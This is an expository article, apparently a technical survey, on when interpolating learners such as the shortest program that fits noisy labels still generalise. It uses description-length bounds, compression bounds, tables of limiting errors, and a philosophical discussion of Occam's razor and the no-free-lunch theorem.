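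Cars are easy to tell apart from cats and dogs, so a network might learn to treat them separately. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 images of cats and dogs instead. About half of these labels were correct by chance, so about 10% of all training labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average error after fitting all the random labels, although the error later rose visibly for some architectures. Under the more typical procedure, continued training again did little harm.

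This doesn't show that overfitting was benign. The study compares each network with earlier versions of itself, and a network that gains nothing from stopping early may still have an error well above the best possible. The final error varied with the share of random labels, but at a fixed sample size more random labels leave fewer correct ones to learn from, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from fitting the noise. The experiments also don't show how the error changes as the sample grows without limit.

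### A case where interpolation is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analyse a kernel method, a simpler learner whose whole course of training they can calculate. It predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between the new input and each training example. A share r of the training labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. The number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples.

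In this setting, the similarity measure behaves like the sum of two parts. A linear part, of strength μ₁, learns the rule. The other part, of strength μ₂, responds only when the new input is itself a training example. It can therefore store a wrong label without affecting any other prediction, like an exception list. Whether early stopping helps depends on how the ratio μ₁/μ₂ compares with

c(r) = 1 / √( π/(2(1 − r)²) − 1 ).

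With 20% random labels, c(r) is about 0.83. If the ratio is larger, the linear part does too much of the fitting, so the random labels distort the learned rule and it is better to stop early. If the ratio is smaller, the error falls throughout training, but the linear part is too weak for the best result. If the ratio is exactly c(r), the interpolator at the end of training has a lower error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time.

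Even when early stopping helps, it may not help much. For a kernel with a ratio of about 0.73, early stopping helps only if more than 26% of labels are random. In the cases Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plotted for this kernel, the gain was a few tenths of a percentage point.

The analysis shows that fitting noise can be harmless if the learner has a separate place to store it. It is unknown whether deep networks develop something similar during training. If they do, they differ from the shortest program, whose stored flips also affect its predictions on new inputs.

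### How short trained networks are

Listing a trained network's weights gives a long description. The networks with 2.7 million parameters were trained on 6,144 images, so at 16 bits per parameter the list takes about 7,000 bits per image. The guarantee for interpolators under arbitrary noise beats a coin toss only if the description takes less than one bit per image. To apply it, we would need a description about 7,000 times shorter that still gives every training label.

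*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a way to estimate the volume of the region around a trained network in which the behaviour stays nearly the same. This volume reflects how likely we would be to find a similar network by chance, and minus its logarithm again acts as a description length. The estimated volume shrank during training. It was also smaller for networks that had learned from poisoned data and generalised badly than for ordinary ones, so the bad networks took more bits to specify. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the estimates may be far from the true volumes even if the two rise and fall together.

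Another approach is to compress the trained network and use the length of the compressed file in an error bound. Wenda Zhou and colleagues did this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019). They compressed a network to about 450 kilobytes, or just under 3 bits per training image, and guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%. This bound is weak, but it is below the 99.9% error of random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5%. On smaller data sets, they obtained bounds of 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 11.6% for MNIST, where guessing has an error of 90% on both. The networks' actual errors were much lower than these bounds.

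Madhow and Wang suggest that their theorem may help explain why such compression works, since a large share of the networks that fit the data behave like smaller ones. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a compression bound requires a short version of the network that training produced, while their own result requires only that some small network exists.

The compressed networks in these studies also make errors on the training data. With noisy labels, such errors are unavoidable below a certain description length. For example, in a two-class task with 50,000 images and 10% random label noise, any interpolator needs at least 23,450 bits on average, or about 2.9 kilobytes, so a shorter compressed version must fail to fit some labels. Compressing a network below this length would show that a similar network has a short description, but not that the interpolator itself does.

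A trained network's error rate doesn't show that the network is small. The nearest-neighbour rule reproduces the noise rate in its predictions, just as Nakkiran and Bansal's network did, yet it stores the entire training set. For CIFAR-10, that takes 24,576 bits per image before compression. The shortest program that fits two-class labels from a simple rule, with some flipped at random, needs less than one bit per image.

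However, a measured error can show that an interpolator is not close to the shortest. Suppose a trained network fits labels with 10% random noise but disagrees with the correct labels on only 2% of new inputs. By Manoj and Srebro's Lemma 4.2, a learner that does this on average returns networks that take at least 0.59 bits per example to describe, in any language fixed in advance. If the correct rule is short, the shortest program that fits a large sample needs only slightly more than 0.47 bits per example.

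## When the smallest interpolator beats a trivial predictor

The table lists the limiting errors of the main classification rules when L* is below 0.5 and the two classes are equally common, so that guessing has an error of 0.5.

| Rule | What it minimises | Label noise | Limiting error | Better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest hypothesis | Description length | None | 0 | Yes |
| Shortest program | Program length | Random | 2L*(1 − L*) | Yes |
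| Shortest program | Program length | Arbitrary | At most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) | Yes |
| Smallest threshold network, weights 0 or 1 | Number of weights | Random | 2L*(1 − L*) | Yes |
| Smallest threshold network, weights 0 or 1 | Number of weights | Arbitrary | At most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) | Yes |
| Random threshold network that fits | Nothing | Random | 2L*(1 − L*) | Yes |
| Smallest threshold network, Q weight values | Number of weights | Arbitrary | At most 1 − Q^(−H(L*)) | If H(L*) is below 1/log Q |
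| Two-part-code MDL with λ at most 1, worst language | λ × description length + bits for the error list | Arbitrary | 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ) | If H(L*) is below λ |
| Shortest description that fits, worst language | Description length | Arbitrary | Up to 1 | Not always |
| Sine wave that fits | Number of real parameters | Random | 0.5 | No |

### Fewer than one bit per example

Most of these entries follow from one calculation. Suppose that an interpolator needs c·mH(L*) bits to fit the noise, and that the rest of its description grows more slowly than m. By Lemma 4.1 of Manoj and Srebro, its limiting error is then at most

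1 − 2^(−cH(L*)).

This is below one half if cH(L*) is below 1, meaning the interpolator takes less than one bit per training example. The threshold is one bit because a predictor that is no better than a coin toss fits m labels with probability 2^(−m). To find one that fits by luck, we have to search through about 2^m predictors. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, a description language has at most 2^k predictors of length k or less, so a list of 2^m predictors needs descriptions of about m bits.

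For programs and for networks with weights of 0 or 1, c is 1. Since H(L*) is less than 1 at every noise level below 50%, both rules beat guessing in the limit. An inefficiency that raised c even slightly would weaken this guarantee. The guarantee would fail above 32% noise if c were 1.1, above 17% if c were 1.5, and above 11% if c were 2.

For networks whose weights each take one of Q values, c is log Q, because the known construction stores only one bit of noise in each weight. If the weights have unlimited precision, no finite c applies, and description length gives no guarantee.

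In the λ family, c is 1/λ. For a good predictor with a short description, the error list adds about mH(L*) to the objective the rule minimizes. An interpolator has no error list, and each bit of its description adds λ, so the rule may select an interpolator of up to mH(L*)/λ bits. At λ = 0.5, this limit is twice the length of the error list.

Exception lists don't have a fixed c. At 30 bits per listed email, they use 30L* bits per training email, which is below one bit only if the noise rate L* is below 3.3%. This limit falls as the sample grows.

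Manoj and Srebro state informally that, in general, a rule that minimises some measure of size should be tempered if the measure lets us encode random corrections at close to the smallest possible size.

The condition on c is sufficient but not always necessary. For networks with many weight values, Harel and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the error, so a network that violates the condition may still predict well. For the λ family with λ at most 1, Zhu and Srebro also prove a matching lower bound. If H(L*) is greater than λ, the error is above one half for some language and some source of data. A guarantee that covers every language therefore needs H(L*) to be below λ, although in a programming language even λ = 0 is enough.

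Random label noise allows a more exact prediction of the error but doesn't change the threshold. Under such noise, Lemma 4.2 of Manoj and Srebro limits KL(L*‖q) to (c − 1)H(L*), where q is the share of new inputs on which the interpolator disagrees with h*. A predictor no better than guessing has q of at least one half, and KL(L*‖0.5) equals 1 − H(L*). The lemma therefore rules out such a predictor if (c − 1)H(L*) is less than 1 − H(L*), which again means that cH(L*) is below 1. The threshold can't be any higher, because in the language where one flag gives the correct label and all the others are coin tosses, the smallest interpolator takes about one bit per email and has an error of 0.5.

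The condition extends to learners with real-valued weights that draw their weights at random from a region instead of picking a single setting. Zhu and colleagues replace description length with the KL divergence between the learner's distribution over predictors and its prior. If the learner draws evenly from a region that holds a share s of the prior, the divergence is log(1/s) bits. A region with a millionth of the prior gives a divergence of about 20 bits, while a single point gives an infinite one.

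### When one class is rare

If one class is rare, always predicting the common class has an error well below one half, and beating a coin toss is no longer much of an achievement. Suppose that a share ρ of inputs belongs to the rarer class according to the correct labels, and that labels flip at random with probability L*. The constant predictor disagrees with the correct label on a share ρ of inputs, so its true error is

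L* + (1 − 2L*)ρ.

The shortest program disagrees with the correct label on a share L* of new inputs in the limit, so its true error is

L* + (1 − 2L*)L*.

The interpolator therefore beats the trivial predictor exactly when ρ > L*, that is, when the rarer class is more common than the noise. The same holds for the smallest threshold network with weights of 0 or 1, and for the nearest-neighbour rule.

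In the extreme case, there is nothing to learn. If every email is legitimate and an annotator marks 20% of them as spam at random, the constant predictor has an error of 20% and the shortest interpolating program has an error of 32%. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) can't do worse than the constant predictor in the limit, because the constant predictor has a very short description and is therefore covered by SRM's guarantee.

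In terms of the recorded labels, which are the only labels available to a learner, the condition is that the rarer label must make up more than 2L*(1 − L*) of the total. With 10% noise, the threshold is 18%, so if 15% of the recorded labels are 1, always predicting 0 is better than using the shortest interpolator.

The interpolator can be more useful than the constant predictor even when its error rate is higher. Suppose that 1% of card payments are fraudulent and that 2% of labels are wrong. The constant predictor has an error of 2.96% and the interpolator an error of 3.92%, but the constant predictor detects no fraud. The argument for Lemma 4.2 also works within each class separately, so the interpolator flags about 98% of fraudulent payments and about 2% of legitimate ones. About a third of the payments it flags are therefore fraudulent.

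Under arbitrary noise, we can only compare the constant predictor with an upper bound on the interpolator's error. Let r be the share of the rarer recorded label, which is also the error of the constant predictor. The bound is below r if

cH(L*) < −log(1 − r).

The right-hand side is the number of bits per example needed to find, by chance, a predictor with error r that fits every label. It is 1 for balanced classes, which gives the earlier condition, but only 0.152 when r is 10%. With c = 1, the guarantee then beats the constant predictor only if some short program has an error below about 2.2%. Under random label noise, an error below about 5.3% is enough.

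### The price of benign interpolation

An interpolator can do better than 2L*(1 − L*), but it has to be longer. Suppose that labels flip at random and that an interpolator disagrees with h* on only a share p of new inputs, where p is smaller than L*. By Lemma 4.2, it needs at least KL(L*‖p) bits per example on top of the H(L*) bits for the noise. The sum simplifies to

L* log(1/p) + (1 − L*) log(1/(1 − p)).

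The table gives this minimum for 10% noise.

| Share of new inputs on which the interpolator disagrees with h*, p | True error | Minimum bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.469 |
| 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.499 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.677 |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.998 |
| 0.000001 | 0.100 | 1.993 |

An interpolator only 6% longer than the shortest could halve the number of wrong reversals on new inputs. Reaching an error of 0.108 takes about 0.21 extra bits per example, which makes the program 44% longer than the shortest. With ten million emails, that is about 6.8 million bits instead of 4.7 million.

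A small change to the seeded program achieves these minimum lengths, up to logarithmic terms. If we fill its table with 1s at rate p instead of L*, a typical row reverses only a fraction p of new inputs. But each row is then less likely to reverse all the right training inputs, so we need more rows and a longer seed to pick one out.

If p is 2^(−30), the seed takes about 3 bits per example at 10% noise, the same as an exception list that uses 30 bits per listed email. The exception list and the original seed are therefore near opposite ends of one scale, along which longer descriptions give fewer wrong reversals. The description is shortest at p = L*, so minimising length rules out the more accurate interpolators.

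Allowing a learner more bits doesn't by itself improve its predictions, because the effect depends on how the learner uses them. With 0.677 bits per example at 10% noise, Lemma 4.2 permits any error from 0.108 to about 0.36.

Overfitting is benign only if p tends to zero as the sample grows. The minimum number of bits per example then grows without limit, though only as fast as L* log(1/p). So under random label noise, no interpolator with a fixed limit on bits per example can be benign. The weighted vote of Barzilai and colleagues is benign when β equals the dimension, but it stores the position of every training point.

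A predictor can be far smaller if it doesn't have to fit every label. SRM reaches an error of 0.1 in the limit with a predictor whose size in bits per example goes to zero. Benign interpolation needs more bits only because it must fit the wrong labels while keeping them from affecting other predictions.

### Stored noise and expressed noise

Nikolaou directly measures this effect on other predictions as the noise that a learner expresses. The table compares five interpolators on the task with one informative feature and sixteen irrelevant coin flips. Excess error is the error above the lowest possible error.

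| Learner | Expressed noise, bits per prediction | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Decision tree, full depth | 0.660 | 0.131 |

"Memorize-and-smooth" is Nikolaou's name for the learner with the table and the majority vote. The sample contains about 2,437 bits of noise, or 0.595 per example, and an exact interpolator stores all of it. The learners' excess errors still differ by a factor of more than 100, and ranking them by expressed noise gives the right order. Each tree in a random forest memorises labels, but averaging many trees largely removes the influence of any single wrong label on predictions for new inputs.

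The ranking also held more widely when Nikolaou varied the learner, the noise level and the sample size. Across the 72 resulting combinations that interpolated noisy labels, the rank correlation between expressed noise and excess error was 0.92. More data did not always reduce the error. When the training set for a neural network with 512 hidden units grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, its expressed noise rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits and its excess error from 0.051 to 0.075.

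This is consistent with the list of description lengths for benign interpolation, where better interpolators are longer. The extra bits there describe the training inputs, while Nikolaou's measure of storage counts only what a model retains about the training labels once we know those inputs. To keep a wrong label from affecting predictions on other inputs, a model has to recognise the input that label belongs to. The memorize-and-smooth learner does this with a table that takes 20 bits per example, 19 for the input and one for the label. At 10% noise, an interpolator with p = 0.01 stores at least 0.21 bits per example about its inputs, and its expressed noise falls from 0.469 to 0.081 bits per prediction.

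Low expression is not enough for good predictions, because a learner can be consistently wrong. Nikolaou also considers the modal prediction, the answer that a learner gives most often at an input over many retrainings. For two classes with labels flipped at random with probability L*, a theorem gives the exact excess error. Each input contributes (1 − 2L*) times the probability that the learner's answer there differs from that of h*. That probability is the chance that a retrained model differs from the modal prediction if the modal prediction agrees with h*, and the chance that it matches the modal prediction otherwise.

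The language of flags shows why both quantities matter. The smallest interpolator picks a different flag after each retraining, but nearly all the flags it might pick are bad. If every bad flag is wrong 90% of the time, its predictions have an entropy of H(0.9) = 0.469 bits each, the same as the shortest program's at 10% noise. Yet its error is 90%, compared with 18% for the shortest program, because its modal prediction is almost always wrong.

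An even simpler case is a constant predictor that always outputs the common class. It expresses no noise, since retraining never changes its prediction. Its excess error is (1 − 2L*)ρ and comes entirely from the rarer class, where its modal prediction is wrong. The shortest interpolator has the right modal prediction in the limit, and its excess error of (1 − 2L*)L* comes entirely from the noise it expresses. Comparing ρ with L* therefore compares the error added by ignoring the input with the error added by expressing the noise.

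## Whether the theorems justify a preference for simplicity

The guarantees for the smallest model that fits the data exactly assume that some model with a short description predicts well. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such results support Occam's razor or assume it.

### Simple classes and simple models

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that recent explanations of deep learning use the word "simplicity" in a new sense. In classical learning theory, a class of predictors is simple if it can't fit many different sets of labels, which is what a low VC dimension means. In the newer explanations, a single predictor is simple, for example because it is smooth or has a short program. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class to how well its members predict. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single predictors, and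 they think using the familiar word hides a substantive assumption.

They draw two norms from the classical theory. A learner must choose from a simple class to have a guarantee that its training error will be close to its true error. If the class is complex, the learner must divide it into simpler subclasses and accept some training errors to choose from a simpler one, as structural risk minimisation (SRM) does. Both norms concern only the difference between training error and true error, so a learner that follows them may still have a class with no good predictor in it.

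Modern networks often satisfy neither norm. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could fit completely random labels, so the class of functions they can represent is not simple. The same networks predicted well when trained on correctly labeled images, even without an explicit penalty on complexity. Mikhail Belkin later proposed that a learner should choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, which he called a very pure form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that nobody has proved that the smoothest or simplest function that fits is generally a good one.

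Judea Pearl anticipated the objection in 1978, in a passage that Sterkenburg (2023) quotes at length in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Pearl had shown that a hypothesis that fits the data is more credible if it comes from a class limited to simple hypotheses. He added that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because any other class with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same result. The same is true of the counting argument for clean labels, which gives a strong guarantee for predictors with ten-bit descriptions because there are at most 1,024 of them. If we had picked 1,024 programs of a million bits each before seeing the data, the guarantee for those would be just as strong. Daniel Herrmann turned this observation into an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that selects small classes of complex hypotheses and has a guarantee parallel to that of Blumer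 and colleagues.

The length of those million-bit programs also depends on the language we write them in. Another language could describe each of them in ten bits, and for any single predictor there is a language that describes it in one bit. The VC dimension of a class is the same in every language, because it depends only on which labels the predictors give.

### The case for a bias towards short programs

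Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that existing theory already explains why large networks predict well. He uses a bound that applies to individual predictors. For any prior P fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h has a true error of at most

training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The learner doesn't have to use this prior itself. If we set P(h) to 2^(−|h|), any predictor with a short program and a low training error must also have a low true error. Wilson concludes that a learner should consider a very large class but prefer its simpler members. He illustrates this with polynomials of degree 15 and a penalty that rises with the power of x. On three test problems, the penalised polynomials did at least as well at every sample size as polynomials of degree 2 and unpenalised ones of degree 15.

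Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is essentially the guarantee for structural risk minimization (SRM), with each predictor treated as its own class. The guarantee is informative only if some predictor with a large prior weight fits the data. Wilson's case therefore depends on whether such predictors exist for real data.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, offer evidence that the theorems justify a preference for simplicity. They used trained networks to compress the labels of standard data sets. Each compressed file contained the network and any extra bits needed to recover the labels from its predictions. For most of the data sets, including CIFAR-10, this file was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. They also turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images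 with one pixel per table column, and trained small image networks on them. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and error bounds calculated from the networks' compressed size came close to their actual errors.

Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence. Even an untrained language model with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complex ones.

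These results show that the data and the models both favour short descriptions, but not that this is why the models predict well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the preference. Their networks learned rules with seven yes-or-no features from 64 of the 128 possible inputs. All the networks had the same structure and were trained until they fitted every training label, but some started with more widely spread random weights, which weakens the preference for simple functions. The networks with the weaker preference predicted much worse when the true rule was simple, but both kinds predicted poorly when it was very complex.

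Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows like 2^K, so complex functions can together be far more probable than simple ones, even if each one is very improbable. The prior weight 2^(−|h|) is just strong enough to offset this growth, because it halves a function's probability for each extra bit.

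### How much the choice of language matters

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an object, still depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found in the 1960s, limits this dependence. If languages A and B can both express every computation, we can write an interpreter for B in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in B turns it into a program in A. If the interpreter takes c bits, then for every predictor h,

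length of h in A ≤ length of h in B + c.

The constant c is the same for all predictors, so its effect per training example shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but it can matter a great deal at finite sample sizes. For example, the earlier 1,000-bit filter with 10% error needs 2,100 bits for everything except the noise. Suppose a less suitable language adds a 100,000-bit interpreter. The guarantee for the shortest interpolator then needs about 192,000 emails to beat a coin toss, compared with about 4,000 in the original language. With ten million emails, the bounds on its error are 0.278 in the original language and 0.283 in the other.

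The theorem also puts no limit on c. We could build a language that describes single flags, as in Zhu and Srebro's unfavourable language, but also allows ordinary programs if they begin with a million zeros. This language can express every computation, so the shortest-program theorem applies to it. But if the bad flags are wrong 40% of the time, describing one that happens to match every training label takes only about 0.737 bits per email. Up to about 1.36 million emails, the shortest interpolator is almost always a flag that gets 40% of new emails wrong. With more emails, a program that takes a vote over many flags becomes shorter, and the error drops to almost zero.

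Nobody would choose this language for practical work, but the invariance theorem gives no reason to exclude it. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Kolmogorov complexity is an objective measure of simplicity.

### What the shortest-program theorem adds

Sterkenburg and colleagues do not discuss the theorem of Manoj and Srebro, which is a counterexample to their claim if we take the claim literally. The theorem bounds the error of a learner that selects a single model, the shortest program that fits the data, for that model's own simplicity. This learner follows neither classical norm, because the class of all programs has infinite VC dimension and the learner does not give up any fit.

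This also weakens Sterkenburg and colleagues' argument that bounds on the difference between training error and true error must be vacuous for interpolators. An interpolator has a training error of zero and a true error of at least L*, so no such bound can be lower than L*. At 10% noise, that only rules out bounds below 0.1. Manoj and Srebro's bound of 0.278 is well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it is informative, although it can't show that overfitting is benign.

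Wilson's inequality alone would not have been enough for this result, because applying it to noisy labels requires knowing that some short program fits them. Manoj and Srebro's construction with the seed shows this. Even then, Wilson's inequality gives only 0.403 at 10% noise and becomes useless at about 20%. Wilson also uses "benign overfitting" in a weaker sense, for models that can fit pure noise but predict well on structured data. When he fitted a standard statistical model to images with some labels altered, its predictions got steadily worse as the share of altered labels rose, which is closer to what this field calls tempered overfitting.

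Pearl's remark still applies to the proof. Manoj and Srebro write that they essentially follow a uniform convergence approach, meaning they bound the errors of all short programs at once. With ten million emails and 10% noise, the learner in effect chooses among about 2^(4.7 million) programs, while there are 2^(10 million) possible sets of labels. If the short programs were replaced by any other list of equally many predictors, fixed in advance, the same bound would hold for every predictor on the list that fits the data.

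However, most lists of that size would contain no predictor that fits. A list of short programs contains one because a programming language can combine a good predictor with a compact correction for its mistakes. The language of flags can't do this, so its shortest interpolator can be wrong almost all the time even though the best predictor has a description of 3.3 bits. For the shortest interpolator to predict well, the language must therefore have short descriptions of the truth plus noise as well as of the truth itself.

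The theorem doesn't explain why a good predictor should be short in the chosen language, just as the classical norms don't explain why the chosen class should contain one. Sterkenburg and colleagues nevertheless see an important difference. The classical guarantees on the gap between training and true error hold even if the class is a bad choice, whereas the newer explanations work only if simple models really are better.

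The counting argument does not fit this contrast, because it limits the error of every program that fits all the labels, whether or not any short program predicts well. For example, if we find a 500,000-bit program that fits a million labels, we can be confident that its error is at most about 0.29, without assuming that the world is simple. If the labels were coin tosses, the shortest program that fits them would almost certainly need close to a million bits, and we would know from its length not to rely on it. We only have to fix the language before seeing the data. Like the guarantee for SRM, this one is stronger for some predictors than for others, and we learn from the data how strong it is for the predictor we get.

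A learner that refuses to trade fit for simplicity can still predict worse as a result. In a second paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves that a rule that always minimises training error cannot have SRM's kind of guarantee if its class has infinite VC dimension. For every large sample size m, he constructs a source with 2m equally likely inputs in which a third of the labels disagree with a reference predictor. On average, about 61% of the sampled examples have inputs that occur only once in the sample. The rule has to copy any wrong labels among these, and it repeats the mistakes when the same inputs come up again. With probability above 1/45, its error exceeds the reference predictor's by at least 1/48. These numbers are small, but they don't shrink as m grows.

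None of this explains the success of deep learning, because nobody has shown that trained networks are close to the shortest programs that fit their data. Error bounds from compressed networks depend on the same unexplained fact, that real data have short descriptions. The gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe remains in this respect.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners are equally accurate on unseen inputs, averaged over every possible way to label them. This is because exactly half of the labelings that agree with the training data give any new input the label 1. A learner that prefers short programs is therefore right half the time on average, and so is one that prefers long programs. This "no free lunch" theorem does not rule out arguments for simplicity that assume some labelings are more likely than others.

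Wolpert's result doesn't contradict the shortest-program theorem, because almost no labelings have a short program. At most about one labeling in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than a plain list of its labels. Wolpert therefore averages almost entirely over problems with nothing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of his theorem for random labels. With high probability, no model with a description much shorter than the data can predict even the training labels noticeably better than guessing. They conclude that such theorems have no direct relevance to real problems, where the labels are highly compressible.

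Sterkenburg has a reply that, unlike this conclusion, does not rely on evidence about real data. He and Peter Grünwald argued that the guarantees of learning theory are relative to a class or language that the user supplies. SRM comes close to the best predictor in whatever class we give it, but it needs more data for predictors that the ordering ranks as complex. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every choice of class or language is bad for some problems, which is consistent with these guarantees.

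Some choice is unavoidable, however. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no learner has a guarantee like SRM's for all functions at once. Such a guarantee is possible only if we can divide the functions into a numbered list of classes, each with finite VC dimension. The set of all functions does not meet this condition, but the set of functions that programs compute does, because we can list programs one by one. The shortest-program theorem therefore compares the learner only with predictors that a computer can run.

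Although the guarantees are relative, Sterkenburg argues that we should prefer simplicity even when we have no idea whether the truth is simple, because the preference can help a lot and does little harm. Suppose we have 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. We can minimise training error over the largest class, or use SRM, which favours the smaller ones. Compared with the guarantee for the first method, the error term in SRM's guarantee is about 44% smaller if the best predictor is already in the class with dimension 25, and about 2% larger if it is only in the largest class. The learner can also see which class SRM chose from, and a choice from one of the last classes suggests that the ordering was poor.

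Sterkenburg directs this argument against the philosopher John Norton, who holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for specific facts about the subject. Sterkenburg thinks preferring simplicity is a sensible strategy even for someone who doesn't know those facts.

The argument applies only partly to the smallest interpolator. An unlucky choice of language can make predictions worse by far more than 2%, as the language of flags shows, and there is no largest class whose guarantee limits the damage. But the length of the resulting interpolator still serves as a warning. If the bad flags are wrong 90% of the time, one that fits the data by luck takes about 3.3 bits per email to describe, far above the one bit per email at which the guarantee stops being useful.

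### Why good predictors might have short descriptions

One possible explanation is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that we accept as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler laws of nature are more likely to be true, though he grants that we can't justify this principle by anything more basic. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the assumption that the world is simple is too strong to accept in general. They also point out that we can't use the world's simplicity to explain the success of machine learning if that success is our evidence that the world is simple. Because simplicity depends on the language of description, the world would also have to be simple in the particular language or network that the learner uses.

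Another explanation is that people make the data simple. Researchers decide what to measure, sort it into categories and put it into a standard form, and this may leave patterns that a machine can find. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explains more in some fields than in others. Text from the internet, for instance, gets little such preparation. Selection may also contribute. Duda, Hart and Stork suggest in their textbook that people tend to ignore problems for which Occam's razor fails. If so, the compressible data sets that Goldblum and colleagues examined may not be typical of all possible problems.

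The most cautious explanation is that simplicity helps in some fields for reasons specific to those fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that networks succeed on photographs because they are good at finding the particular statistical structure that photographs have, including regular relations among many pixels at once. Damien Teney and colleagues report that the usual preference for simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for tables of data. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' good results on tables, since a network can predict well without being the best choice. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this local approach as something of a retreat, because it means giving up on a general principle of induction.

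For the shortest-program theorem, it is enough to assume that the task at hand has a good predictor that is short compared with the number of examples. The predictor doesn't have to be simple in any everyday sense, and with plenty of data the assumption is weak. With ten million examples, the existence of a million-bit program with 10% error guarantees that the shortest interpolator's expected error is at most about 0.33. With 10,000 examples, the assumption is much stronger, because a program with the same error can have at most about 4,200 bits, or 525 characters of plain text, if the guarantee is to beat a coin toss. Whether such a program exists depends on the task, and assuming that the world as a whole is simple doesn't settle it.
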